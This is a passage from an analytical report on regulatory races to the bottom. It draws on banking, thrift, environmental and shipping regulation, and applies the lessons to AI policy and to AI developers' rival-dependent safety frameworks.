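The average gain across all counties was about 20 points. The timing also fits. When the regulator closed in 2011, non-banks' share jumped in the counties most exposed to the closure, and when regulators finalized the rule on collection rights in 2013, it jumped in the counties most exposed to that rule.

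These comparisons show that regulation mattered, but not how much of the national growth it caused. To estimate this, Buchak and colleagues built a model in which banks, online lenders and other non-banks compete on price and convenience. In the model, non-banks would hardly have grown if the regulatory burden and online technology had both stayed at 2008 levels. Stricter regulation alone would have added about 12 percentage points to their share, roughly 60% of the growth, and better technology alone about 6 points, roughly 30%. An earlier draft put the figures at 55% and 35%, according to Chicago Booth's *What’s Driving the Growth in ‘Shadow Banking’*.

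The 60% figure is less reliable than the county results because the model contains no direct measure of regulation. It estimates the regulatory burden on banks from the business they lost to conventional non-banks, after allowing for interest rates. This assumes that neither group's service improved relative to the other's. If banks lent less for some other reason, such as caution after their losses in the crisis, the estimate would include that effect too.

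Banks apparently responded to the rules by lending less, and non-banks served the borrowers they gave up. Lower prices were not the main reason non-banks won these customers, since conventional non-banks charged only about 0.03 percentage points less interest than banks, and online lenders charged 0.13 points more. Customers can therefore move to lightly regulated firms even if those firms aren't cheaper. However, a capital requirement directly limits how much a bank can lend, whereas a duty to test a product doesn't limit how many customers a firm can serve. *Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking* (2018), by the same authors, also found that disruptions in the market where lenders resell their loans affect lending much more than changes in capital requirements do.

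The non-banks' loans were hardly any riskier. Among standard mortgages made between 2010 and 2013, their borrowers were about 0.02 percentage points more likely to fall 60 days behind on payments within two years. But Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies, had agreed to buy these loans, so both kinds of lender had to meet the same standards. The economy was also recovering, and careless lending does the most damage in a downturn.

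Non-banks have done worse in bad times. They had a large share of the market before the housing crash and then retreated amid widespread failures, according to a policy brief from SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford. During the Covid pandemic, Congress let many borrowers postpone their payments. *Shadow Bank Distress and Household Debt Relief*, by Piskorski, Cherry and colleagues, found that non-banks granted this relief at a rate 27% lower than banks did, under the same policy and with similar borrowers. Non-banks with more capital granted it much more often. A law that treats all firms alike may therefore protect customers less well if some firms can't afford to carry it out.

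Buchak and colleagues cautioned that the shift to non-banks isn't necessarily harmful. Non-banks don't fund themselves with government-guaranteed deposits, so the banking system may be more stable if they make the loans. But the public still bears some of the risk, since nearly 80% of online lenders' mortgages had some form of government guarantee by 2015.

### A licence worth protecting

The mortgage study shows that banks gave up business, but not whether they took more risk with the business they kept. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, offered a reason they might. Deposit insurance protects savers if their bank fails, so they have little reason to avoid a risky bank. The owners keep the profits if a gamble succeeds, and the insurer pays most of the losses if it doesn't. Yet American deposit insurance worked well for most of its first fifty years,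 until serious trouble began in the early 1980s.

Keeley's explanation was that banking licences had become less valuable. While regulation limited competition, a bank's owners could expect steady profits, which they would lose if the bank failed. Economists call the value of these expected profits the licence's charter value or franchise value. Competition reduced that value, so the owners had less reason to protect the licence.

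Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000) modelled this mathematically in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*. In their model, a bank gambles if the extra profit it expects this year is greater than the chance of failure multiplied by the value of its future profits.

Suppose a bank lends out $100 million of deposits and has no capital of its own. Safe loans return 8%. Risky loans have an 80% chance of returning 12% and a 20% chance of losing a fifth of their value, which would ruin the bank. The risky loans return less on average (5.6%), but the bank's owners don't bear the losses. If the owners discount future profits at 10% a year, the bank's licence is worth ten times the yearly profit from safe lending.

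| Interest paid to depositors | Yearly profit from safe loans | Expected yearly profit from risky loans | Extra profit from gambling | Value of the licence | Expected loss of licence value from gambling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $5.0m | $7.2m | $2.2m | $50m | $10m |
| 6% | $2.0m | $4.8m | $2.8m | $20m | $4m |
| 7.5% | $0.5m | $3.6m | $3.1m | $5m | $1m |

A bank that pays depositors 3% has too much to lose by gambling. Competition for deposits raises that rate and makes the bank's licence less valuable. Once the rate passes about 6.5%, gambling becomes the better choice, even though the loans available to the bank haven't changed.

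Careless banks can also drive this process. A bank that intends to gamble can offer depositors 8.5% and still expect to make $2.8 million a year, whereas a careful bank would lose money at that rate. The gambler therefore attracts deposits, and careful banks have to pay more to keep theirs. This connects links 4 and 5 of the argument about lighter rules, although every bank in the model faces the same rules. An exempt rival could have a similar effect by reducing banks' expected future profits.

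Regulators usually respond by requiring owners to put up capital, which they lose if the bank fails. Jiang, Matvos and colleagues (2020), in *Which Banks are (Over) Levered*, put debt at about 90% of banks' assets, so owners' capital is roughly a tenth. If the bank paying 7.5% had to add $10 million of capital, the extra profit from gambling would fall from $3.1 million to about $1.3 million. But if that capital costs the owners 12% a year and earns 8% in safe loans, profit from safe lending falls to $0.1 million and the licence is worth only $1 million, so the bank still gambles.

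Capital requirements can therefore make a bank more careful, because its owners have more of their own money at risk, or less careful, because its licence becomes less valuable. Hellmann and colleagues concluded that the requirements work better when combined with a limit on the interest paid to depositors. Such a limit makes savers pay for safety through lower interest and protects established banks' profits, which is what critics of regulation complain about.

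Early evidence agreed with the theory. Keeley's working paper used data on 85 large American banking companies from 1970 to 1986. Companies with a high stock-market value relative to their assets held more capital and paid lower interest on large uninsured deposits, a sign that depositors thought them safer. *Banks with something to lose*, a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that banks with more valuable franchises also held more capital and took less risk in 1986–94. In both studies, though, good managers might have made a bank both valuable and careful, in which case the value of the licence wouldn't be the cause.

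### When competition makes banks safer

Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, reviewed this research and described the evidence as mixed. They also showed that competition can, in theory, reduce risk, because banks compete for borrowers as well as deposits. A bank with little competition can charge borrowers more, which may lead them to take bigger risks.

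Suppose a builder borrows to finance one of two projects. One always returns 10%, while the other returns 14% half of the time and otherwise leaves him bankrupt, with nothing to repay the bank. If the loan costs 4%, the safe project earns him 6% and the risky one an average of 5%, so he chooses the safe one. If the loan costs 8%, the safe project earns him 2% and the risky one an average of 3%, so he chooses the risky one. The bank has made its loan riskier by charging more. Competition that brings the rate below 6% makes both the builder and the bank safer, because he then chooses the safe project.

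In a 2005 draft, *Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, Boyd, De Nicolò and Abu Jalal suggested that the evidence was mixed partly because most studies had a good measure of either risk or competition, but not both. In *Bank Competition, Risk, and Asset Allocations* (2007), they used data on about 2,500 American banks and about 2,600 banks in 134 less industrialised countries. They found that banks facing more competition were less likely to fail, as their theory predicted.

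Later studies haven't settled whether competition makes banks riskier. David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo pointed out in 2010 that lower loan rates also reduce a bank's income from borrowers who repay, which it needs to cover losses on those who don't. In their model, more competition tends to make banks safer in very concentrated markets and riskier in markets that are already competitive. Liangliang Jiang, Ross Levine and Chen Lin studied the gradual removal of barriers between banks in different American states, which is closer to an experiment than a comparison of concentrated and competitive markets. They found that competition increased risk. Thorsten Beck, Olivier De Jonghe and Glenn Schepens compared countries in 2013 and found that competition harmed stability more where deposit insurance was more generous, which suggests that the effect of competition depends partly on who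 pays when a bank fails.

A bank can also become more careful and still be more likely to fail. In the model in *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking*, lower profit margins bring banks closer to failure, and banks may respond by making safer loans. But the safer loans don't fully offset the lower margins, so the banking system becomes less stable. A study that measured only how carefully banks chose their loans would miss this. Similarly, an AI developer could keep all its safety tests but no longer have the money or staff to deal with an emergency.

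### The savings and loan crisis

The most expensive American example of lighter rules for lenders involved savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and mainly made home loans. The effect of the lighter rules is difficult to isolate because the thrifts were already in serious trouble before lawmakers relaxed the rules.

For decades, thrifts had made mortgages at fixed rates for up to 30 years, partly because federal rules gave them little choice. When interest rates rose sharply after 1979, a thrift could be earning 8% on old mortgages while savers expected more than 10%. Legal limits on deposit rates didn't solve the problem, because savers could move to money market funds, which were free to pay market rates. These funds grew from about $4 billion in 1977 to more than $200 billion in 1982. At the end of that year, 415 thrifts with total assets of $220 billion were insolvent,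 according to *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, an official history by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

Congress and the thrifts' regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, responded by loosening the rules in several ways:

- They phased out the limits on deposit rates, and Congress raised the insurance on each account from $40,000 to $100,000.
- A 1982 law let federal thrifts put much more of their money into commercial property and business loans. Some states gave their own thrifts even wider powers, partly to stop them switching to a federal licence.
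- The Bank Board reduced the capital requirement from 5% of deposits to 3% and adopted accounting rules that made weak thrifts look stronger.
- It dropped a rule that a thrift owned by shareholders had to have at least 400 of them, so a single property developer could now own one.

Lawmakers removed the deposit-rate limits after exempt firms had taken customers from those subject to the limits, which is also an example of link 6.

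For a time, new thrifts faced especially light capital rules. They had up to 20 years to reach the full 3% requirement, so they needed only 0.15% in the first year. A new thrift with $2 million of capital could therefore take in about $1.3 billion of deposits that year. In November 1983, the Bank Board began requiring newly licensed thrifts to hold 7%, more than it required of established ones.

The FDIC counted 415 insolvent thrifts in 1982 and 705 in 1985. The table groups its yearly figures for failures.

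| Years | Thrifts that failed | Their total assets | Estimated cost | Cost as a share of assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–82 | 118 | $43bn | $3.5bn | 8% |
| 1983–85 | 131 | $41bn | $8.7bn | 21% |
| 1986–88 | 314 | $131bn | $61.5bn | 47% |

Costs kept growing after 1988. In *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis*, an article in an FDIC journal, Curry and Shibut noted that published estimates of the total ranged from less than $100 billion to $500 billion. They calculated that it had reached about $153 billion by the end of 1999. Taxpayers paid $124 billion of this, and the thrift industry paid the rest.

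Interest-rate losses explain why so many thrifts were insolvent in 1982, but not most of the final cost. A national commission estimated in 1993 that closing the insolvent thrifts in 1983 would have cost about $25 billion. Interest rates had fallen by the mid-1980s, which should have made failures cheaper, but the cost per dollar of assets rose almost sixfold between the first and last periods in the table, as bad loans and property investments replaced old mortgages as the main source of losses.

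The other $128 billion or so can't all be due to lighter rules. Regulators left insolvent thrifts open for years, partly because the insurance fund couldn't afford to close them. In 1986 a collapse in oil prices brought down property prices in Texas, and a tax reform made commercial property less attractive to investors. Some thrifts were also defrauded by their owners or managers.

Deposit insurance made the lighter rules much more dangerous. The owner of an insolvent thrift had nothing left to lose, and could raise money to gamble with by offering savers a high interest rate on insured accounts. The insurance attracted many savers who would otherwise have stayed away, and the thrift's wider powers gave it more ways to gamble with their money. Because each made the other more harmful, the cost cannot be divided between them.

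Commercial banks are a rough comparison, because they had the same insurance limit but stricter capital rules. About 1,600 of them failed or needed assistance between 1980 and 1994, costing the insurance fund about $36 billion. That is less than a quarter of the cost of the thrift crisis, though the banks had more than twice the thrifts' assets. Deposit insurance alone therefore wasn't enough to cause losses on the thrifts' scale. But the comparison exaggerates the effect of lighter rules, since banks had fewer long-term mortgages and began the decade in better health.

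Failing thrifts also hurt careful competitors. In Texas, failing thrifts bid up deposit rates so much that healthy banks and thrifts had to pay more too, as the model by Hellmann and colleagues would predict. The higher rates put pressure on careful firms' profits, but this isn't evidence that those firms took more risk in response.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

An AI developer has no insured deposits, so it can't finance a reckless project by offering savers a high interest rate with a government guarantee. Its investors can lose everything they put in, and they may stop funding a company that looks likely to fail. AI developers therefore have no close equivalent to the thrifts that stayed open for years after becoming insolvent.

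The licence-value argument can hold without deposit insurance, however. Hellmann and colleagues reported that their main results still held when they removed deposit insurance from the model. The argument depends on someone other than the owners bearing part of the loss, as happens when an AI accident does more damage than the developer can pay for.

How much a developer has to lose depends on its expected future profits. Suppose skipping a test brings in $100 million and creates a 1% chance of an accident that destroys the company. The expected loss from an accident is $5 billion for a developer worth $500 billion but only $10 million for one worth $1 billion, so only the smaller developer gains by skipping the test. This is a reason to worry about lighter rules for small entrants, and about competition that makes the leaders less valuable. The difference in incentives would be smaller if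 releasing a model early also earned the larger company much more money.

The comparison also assumes that an accident would ruin the developer responsible. A bank regulator can close a failed bank, and in Hellmann and colleagues' model it always does. No American AI law requires a frontier developer to hold a licence that it would automatically lose after a serious accident. If customers and investors forgave the accident, or nobody could trace the harm to a particular model, even a very valuable developer would have less reason to be careful.

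Boyd and de Nicoló's argument for competition is harder to apply to AI. It depends on borrowers taking bigger risks when their loans cost more, and charging a business more for a chatbot doesn't generally make the chatbot more dangerous. This removes one reason to expect competition to make AI safer, but it also makes the banking data harder to use, because those data combine the effects of competition for deposits and competition for borrowers. Even a clear result for banks wouldn't show how AI developers respond to an exempt rival.

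## Competition between states and countries over rules

Link 6 of the argument about lighter rules is that governments lower standards to keep firms. American states did this in the early 1980s when they gave their thrifts wider powers, partly to stop them switching to a federal licence. Researchers have looked for the same behaviour in company law, pollution control, bank supervision and shipping. Whether it occurs seems to depend largely on how a rule attaches to a firm. Governments have a reason to undercut each other if a firm can choose its rules by choosing where to register or build, but moving its offices achieves little if the rules cover whatever it sells in a place.

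### Company charters

An American company can register in any state, wherever it does business, and that state's law then governs relations between the company's managers and shareholders. States charge for registration, so they gain by offering law that companies like. Most of the largest companies are registered in Delaware. *The Market for Corporate Law Redux* (Romano, 2014) estimates that Delaware's income from registrations averaged 17% of its tax revenue between 1966 and 2000.

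In 1974 William Cary, a law professor who had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued that competition between states to register companies hurts shareholders, and called it a "race for the bottom". Managers choose where their companies register, so states compete to please managers. Cary thought Delaware's courts had become too favorable to them.

Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that managers also have to satisfy investors. If a state's law lets managers enrich themselves, investors pay less for shares in its companies. Raising money then costs those companies more, and a rival can buy them cheaply and replace the managers. Managers who want to keep their jobs should therefore choose the law that shareholders prefer.

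Romano sided with Winter and read the evidence as showing that competition has generally made shareholders better off. She also explained how states can compete even though few try to lure companies away from Delaware. Most newly public companies register either in their home state or in Delaware, so other states compete defensively, copying Delaware's rule changes to keep the companies they have. Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar doubted that this amounts to competition, because other states earn too little from registrations to make competing worthwhile.

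Even if Winter was right about shareholders, his argument doesn't carry over to safety. Romano's case assumes that company law has no significant effects on outsiders. An investor who dislikes a company's charter can sell the shares, and the falling price puts pressure on the managers. When the harm falls on outsiders, neither the managers nor the state get such a signal from the share price.

### Factories and pollution

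The fear that states would relax pollution controls to attract business was a powerful argument for the federal environmental laws of the early 1970s (Graham 1998, *Environmental Protection & the States*). Richard Stewart set out the theory in 1977. A state with strict standards may lose factories to a state with laxer ones, and since no state can rely on the others to stay strict, each may choose laxer rules than its residents want.

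Suppose two states want a factory that would bring its host $12 million a year in wages and taxes. Its pollution would do $2 million of harm a year under a strict rule and $5 million under a lax one. The owner prefers the laxer state, or chooses at random if the rules are the same. If both states are strict, each has an even chance of a $10 million net gain, which averages $5 million. A state that relaxes its rule gets the factory for certain and gains $7 million. The other state gets nothing, so it relaxes its rule too, and the average gain for each falls to $3.5 million.

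Richard Revesz disputed this in 1992, relying partly on a model by the economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab in which small communities compete for investment. If a community taxes factories only for the services they use and suffers all their pollution itself, it weighs higher wages against dirtier air and chooses about the right standard. The example above depends on a large gain from hosting a factory, which the model leaves out.

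Revesz also argued that states compete in several ways at once. If Congress imposed the strict rule on both states, one of them could offer the factory a tax break of $1 million and still expect $9 million. Its rival would then offer a bigger one. The air would stay cleaner, but the states would keep competing through tax breaks, leaving less money for schools or roads.

Revesz accepted that pollution crossing state borders is a good reason for federal rules. If nine-tenths of the harm in the example drifted out to sea, a state would gain $5.6 million instead of $2 million by undercutting its strict neighbour. Governments can also be too strict. Swire, a law professor, described local opposition to unwanted projects ("not in my back yard") as a race to the bottom in reverse.

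In *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, Konisky (2007) tested for a race to the bottom in how American states enforced federal rules on air, water and hazardous waste between 1985 and 2000. The theory predicts that a state will cut enforcement if its competitors are laxer but do nothing if they are stricter. Konisky found that states did respond to the states they compete with for investment, but they did not follow this pattern, as some weakened their enforcement and others strengthened it.

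More recently, Konisky and Woods's *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited* did find the lopsided pattern in 35 years of enforcement of air pollution and surface mining rules. For mining, the pattern was stronger under Republican presidents. The longer period is a reason to give the newer result more weight, but the study covers a different set of programmes, so it doesn't simply overturn the older result.

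These states couldn't legally go below the federal standards, so they competed in other ways. Besides enforcing less, many states have passed laws that forbid their own agencies to regulate pollution more strictly than federal law does. Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, found that economic competition between states helped these laws spread. A national minimum standard can therefore stop states from lowering the written rule without stopping them from competing over whether to exceed it.

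### Two supervisors for the same bank

Banking offers a cleaner test of whether local officials apply the same rules more gently. An American bank with a state licence has both a state and a federal supervisor, and under a 1994 law the two generally take turns examining it every 12 or 18 months. The schedule doesn't depend on the bank's health, so neither supervisor should systematically find it in worse condition. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used this rotation to compare the ratings each kind of supervisor gave.

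Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did, and state supervisors were more likely to raise it again. In a 2013 draft, Agarwal and colleagues reported that the difference was largest for the rating of a bank's management, which leaves examiners the most room for judgement. They considered three explanations:

- State supervisors were protecting the local economy. This had the most support. A typical rise in a state's unemployment (one standard deviation) made its supervisors about 50% more lenient relative to federal ones.
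- They lacked skill or money. States that spent more on training and had more experienced examiners were less lenient.
- They were corrupt or hoped for jobs at banks. The data didn't support this. Examiners in lenient states were less likely to move into finance.

Leniency may have harmed banks. The more lenient a bank's state supervisor had been than its federal one, the more likely the bank was to end up in serious trouble, with a gap one standard deviation larger associated with an increase of about 40%. More new banks also opened in, or moved to, lenient states. Competition for firms would produce this pattern, but Agarwal and colleagues didn't show that states were lenient in order to attract banks, or that banks came because of the leniency.

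The state supervisors' association (CSBS, 2012) objected to an early version of the study in a letter to the researchers. It wrote that state and federal examiners consult each other, so a rating often can't be attributed to one side. But consultation should make the two sides' ratings more alike, which would hide a difference rather than create one. CSBS also rejected the assumption that a harsher rating is the correct one, since a local examiner may know things that a national agency misses. This is a fair point about any single rating, but the link with later trouble counts against it as a general explanation.

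Another complaint was that two of the four researchers worked in the Federal Reserve System, which supervises some of these banks. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the Federal Reserve made 76% of the downgrades at the banks it shared with state supervisors. But the FDIC, where none of the four worked, made 65% of those at the banks it shared.

### Ship registries and port inspections

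Shipowners choose their regulator when they choose a flag, because under international law the country whose flag a ship flies is mainly responsible for its safety. Panama began to attract foreign owners in the 1920s, and Liberia opened a registry in 1948. Such registries charged low fees, taxed little and let owners hire cheaper crews, and many inspected ships rarely or badly. Today Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register more than two-fifths of the world's shipping by tonnage.

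A wrecked tanker seldom pollutes the country where it is registered. In March 1978 the Liberian-registered *Amoco Cadiz* broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. French voters could not make Liberia inspect its ships, but France could inspect any ship that entered its ports. In 1982, fourteen European maritime authorities agreed in Paris that each would inspect a quarter of the foreign ships that called at its ports.

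The system works in several steps:

1. Inspectors board a ship and check its certificates, equipment and crew.
2. If they find serious defects, they detain it until the owner makes repairs, and the owner loses income every day it is idle.
3. The authorities share their results and publish lists that rank each flag by how often its ships were detained over three years.
4. Ships under badly ranked flags get more inspections, so a lax flag becomes expensive to fly.
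5. Registries that want to keep their customers start turning away bad ships. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have both earned a place on the best list.

The last step reverses the direction of competition, because a registry can now lose business by being too lax. Asian and Pacific countries set up a similar system in 1993, and other regions followed.

Detentions and losses both fell. In the Paris group's figures, more than 9% of inspections led to a detention in 2000 and about 3% in 2010, though the rate rose to around 4% in the early 2020s. The insurer Allianz counted 27 large ships lost worldwide in 2024, compared with more than 200 a year in the early 1990s, although the fleet has grown. Inspections can't explain the whole decline, because navigation and weather forecasting also improved and owners had to adopt safety management systems from 1998. In 2008, Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia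 and François-Charles Wolff found more direct evidence of the effect of inspections in Swedish records. After an inspection, a ship had about 63% fewer defects at its next one. Some of that drop may be chance, if inspectors tended to pick ships at their worst.

Port inspections influence only ships that need the ports. Since 2022, hundreds of old tankers have carried Russian oil to buyers who make few checks. These tankers often sail under obscure or false flags and largely avoid ports with strict inspections.

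### When strict rules spread

The political scientist David Vogel used the term "California effect" for the opposite of a race to the bottom. Federal law let California set stricter emission standards for cars than the rest of the country, and from 1977 other states could adopt California's standards. California was too large a market to abandon, so carmakers learned to build cleaner cars. In 1990 Congress brought the national standards close to California's. Similarly, German carmakers that already built cleaner cars for America supported stricter European standards, which were harder for their French and Italian rivals to meet.

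The effect requires a large, rich market whose government wants strict rules, and a rule that applies to the product itself. California could refuse to admit a polluting car, but not a clean car made in a polluting factory. The effect is also more likely if some firms gain from the stricter rule and lobby for it. It is uncertain how often these conditions are met. Saikawa, in *Policy Diffusion of Automobile Emission Standards*, noted that researchers still debate whether countries race to the bottom or the top.

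Law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" to describe how companies come to follow European Union rules worldwide, even where no law requires it. She gave five conditions for the effect, which the table applies to the EU's duties for developers of the most capable AI models.

| Condition | Does it hold for frontier AI? |
|---|---|
| The market is large | Yes. The EU has about 450 million people |
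| The government can enforce its rules | Uncertain. The Commission could not fine model developers until August 2026 |
| It chooses strict rules | Mostly. The duties are stricter than those of the American states |
| Firms can't escape by moving | Partly. The duties apply wherever a developer has its offices, but it can keep a model out of Europe |
| Making one version for everyone is cheaper | Partly. Training and testing a second model is expensive, but blocking users by country is cheap |

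The last condition matters most. When the EU required a standard charging port, Apple switched its phones to USB-C worldwide because making two kinds of phone wasn't worthwhile. Similarly, if a developer tests a model for dangerous capabilities to satisfy European rules, the same test covers its users elsewhere. But the developer could restrict what the model may answer for European users alone.

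### Arbitrage, fragmentation and the race with China

In *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold treat AI rules as a game between governments and companies. Within one country, the government first decides whether to regulate. Companies then comply or evade, and the government either steps up enforcement or tolerates the evasion. Finally, companies can leave the country, as Google and Meta left China. Governments also compete with each other for investment, and companies play one government off against another.

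If governments tolerate gaps between their laws, companies can use the laxest one, but if each government insists on its own rules, companies have to make different products for different countries, which raises costs and may keep some products out of some countries. Lancieri and colleagues describe four possible results: countries live with each other's different rules, agree on common ones, follow a single powerful regulator such as the EU, or split into separate markets.

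They expect mostly separate rules, with cooperation on a few subjects, and think a Brussels effect is unlikely in the near future. Governments see AI as part of national security and industrial policy, and Meta and Apple have already delayed products in Europe. The framework is useful for sorting events, but their prediction would be hard to prove wrong because it allows for both separate rules and some cooperation.

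Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, describes a different motive. He argues that governments weaken safety rules because they fear a rival country will build powerful AI first, even if no company threatens to leave. He calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it makes sense only if a lead gained by moving fast will last, safety rules slow developers down a lot, and a country that gets ahead without safeguards is safer overall. If every country relaxes its rules, none gains a lasting lead and all face more danger. This argument has the same structure as Stewart's argument about factories, except that countries are competing for national security.

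Abiri's best evidence concerns the first assumption. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. This suggests that leads are short, though even a short one could be valuable if the leader used it to improve its next system faster. His evidence on the second assumption is weaker. He argues that good rules often help innovation, but much of the research he cites is about environmental regulation, which one review he cites found generally has small effects on competitiveness. That finding may not apply to AI, because a delay of several months could cost an AI developer much more, relative to its revenue, than a filter costs a factory.

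Abiri also gives the example of China, where the government's 2023 draft rules for generative AI would have required a licence before release. The final version dropped this requirement for most services but kept the content rules, security assessments and registration of algorithms. Chinese officials don't publish their deliberations, so Abiri has to infer their motive from the changes.

Opponents of strict rules say these rules drive development abroad. *Antitrust at a Crossroads*, from the technology industry group ACT, warns that capital and talent will move to countries friendlier to innovation if the United States copies Europe. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave. Anthropic told the US government in 2025 that American developers might have to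 relocate overseas, but because of a shortage of electricity rather than safety rules.

The EU's main duties apply to models offered there, wherever the developer is based, so the threat of relocation puts less pressure on AI safety rules than on rules for factories or ship registration. Developers could more realistically threaten to withhold a product, which could lead a government to relax its rules so that its citizens don't miss out. Governments are more likely to compete to host developers over matters that depend on location, such as taxes, electricity and copyright rules for training data.

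### What governments did in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 more than 40 European companies asked the EU to postpone parts of the AI Act for two years. The Commission said there would be no pause, but in November it proposed one for the duties on high-risk uses. After months of negotiation, the EU moved those duties from August 2026 to December 2027, as Observer reported.

The official reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies need in order to comply weren't ready. That was true, but the Commission also wanted to make Europe more competitive, and either motive would have produced a delay. The EU kept the duties for developers of the most capable models, the companies in the AI race, which is evidence against fear of losing that race as the main cause. The delay applied to established firms and entrants alike, so it gave entrants no new advantage.

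In the United States, President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order in January 2025, calling its requirements onerous. The federal government also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome.

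Officials openly cited competition with China as a motive. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation" and to avoid European-style rules. That motive supports Abiri's account better than the idea that governments relax rules to attract firms, since the leading developers were already American. Officials may still have been doing companies a favour. In March 2025, OpenAI and Google had both asked for federal law to override state laws, both citing competition with China. Public statements can't show whether officials believed this argument or merely found it convenient, and by Carpenter and Moss's standard, a policy that matches a company's request isn't proof of capture.

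The states have mostly moved toward more regulation. California has more to lose than any other state if AI companies leave. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he pointed out that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A year later he signed the milder SB 53. New York and Illinois could then have attracted developers by not regulating, but both passed similar laws.

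New York weakened its bill to match California's law more closely, while Illinois went further by adding audits. This looks more like the pattern in Konisky's first study, in which states followed each other in both directions, than like a race to the bottom. It also resembles the California effect, because a developer that has written a safety framework for California can publish the same one in New York at little extra cost.

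Because transparency laws cost developers little, their spread is little evidence about whether states would copy a rule that made developers delay a model or give up customers. The Illinois audits will be more expensive, so whether other states adopt them will be a better test. It is unclear why New York weakened its bill. Company lobbying, the federal threats and a wish for uniform rules could each explain it.

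Competition may also keep governments from writing rules at all. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how British ministers after Brexit promoted a "pro-innovation" approach, in which existing regulators would oversee AI lightly. The government elected in 2024 promised a law on the most powerful models, but its AI update of September 2026 listed no such bill. Britain also set up the first national AI safety institute, so its ministers were concerned about the danger. A researcher who counted only the standards that governments lowered would miss a law that was never introduced, because it leaves no vote or repeal to study.

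## What AI developers have done under competitive pressure

Several leading AI developers say in their safety policies that they may do less on safety if their rivals do less. These policies are good evidence that competition affects how careful developers plan to be. They are weaker evidence about the effects of lighter rules for entrants, because they refer to careless rivals of any age or size. Outside raters also give poor safety marks to some of the oldest and richest companies.

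### Safety policies that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. A model with "High" capability in one of these areas needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. OpenAI says it will halt development at the "Critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

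OpenAI also explains what it may do if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. Once it has rigorously confirmed that this has happened, it can lower its own requirements in that area on three conditions:

- The change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- Its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to support this claim.

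The reasoning is that a safeguard prevents little harm if a criminal can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests, and a rival's equally capable model blocks 10%. The third condition alone would let OpenAI block as few as 11%. The first might require blocking many more, depending on how many criminals would never find or use the rival's model. But if nearly all of them could easily switch, weaker safeguards at OpenAI would add little to the total risk, and the least careful developer would largely determine how careful the others had to be.

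OpenAI also considers its rivals in routine decisions. Its internal safety group counts the baseline risk from other companies' models as one factor when judging whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI sets its three conditions for explicitly reducing requirements and doesn't repeat them for this judgement.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after it appeared, and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version clearer than the old one, but argued that it was not much of a commitment because OpenAI had said too little about how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

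Anthropic made its safeguards depend on other developers before OpenAI did. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) traces a similar clause in Anthropic's policy to 2023, when it covered only an "extreme emergency". Anthropic broadened it a year later.

| Developer and date | What a rival's conduct can change | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if another developer passes, or is about to pass, one of its danger thresholds without equivalent ones | It would press the US government to regulate |
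| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Whether Google adopts its own measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones | No specific conditions |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model reaches the highest risk level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a rival's earlier release can keep it below that level | No separate clause about rivals |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI may lower its requirements after a rival's release | The three conditions above |
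| Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic promises to delay a very powerful model only if it has a clear lead or its competitors are also careful | It keeps its existing safeguards |

The framework that Elon Musk's xAI published in August 2025 relies more on numerical limits. For example, xAI aimed for its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 requests for restricted information, a limit that doesn't depend on what rivals do.

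OpenAI doesn't appear to have used its clause. In May 2026 it called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and in August it applied it to a new model, Astra. Axios reported later that month that the company would rewrite its safety rules after a serious incident.

Like the players in the AI race experiment, these developers are prepared to follow a rival's unsafe choice. A player could respond within two minutes, whereas OpenAI has promised to check the facts, announce its decision and stay safer than the rival.

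### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic made the most important change, dropping a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safety measures kept the risk acceptable. The commitment appeared in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) and implied that the company would pause if its models became dangerous faster than it could make them safe. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, does not include it.

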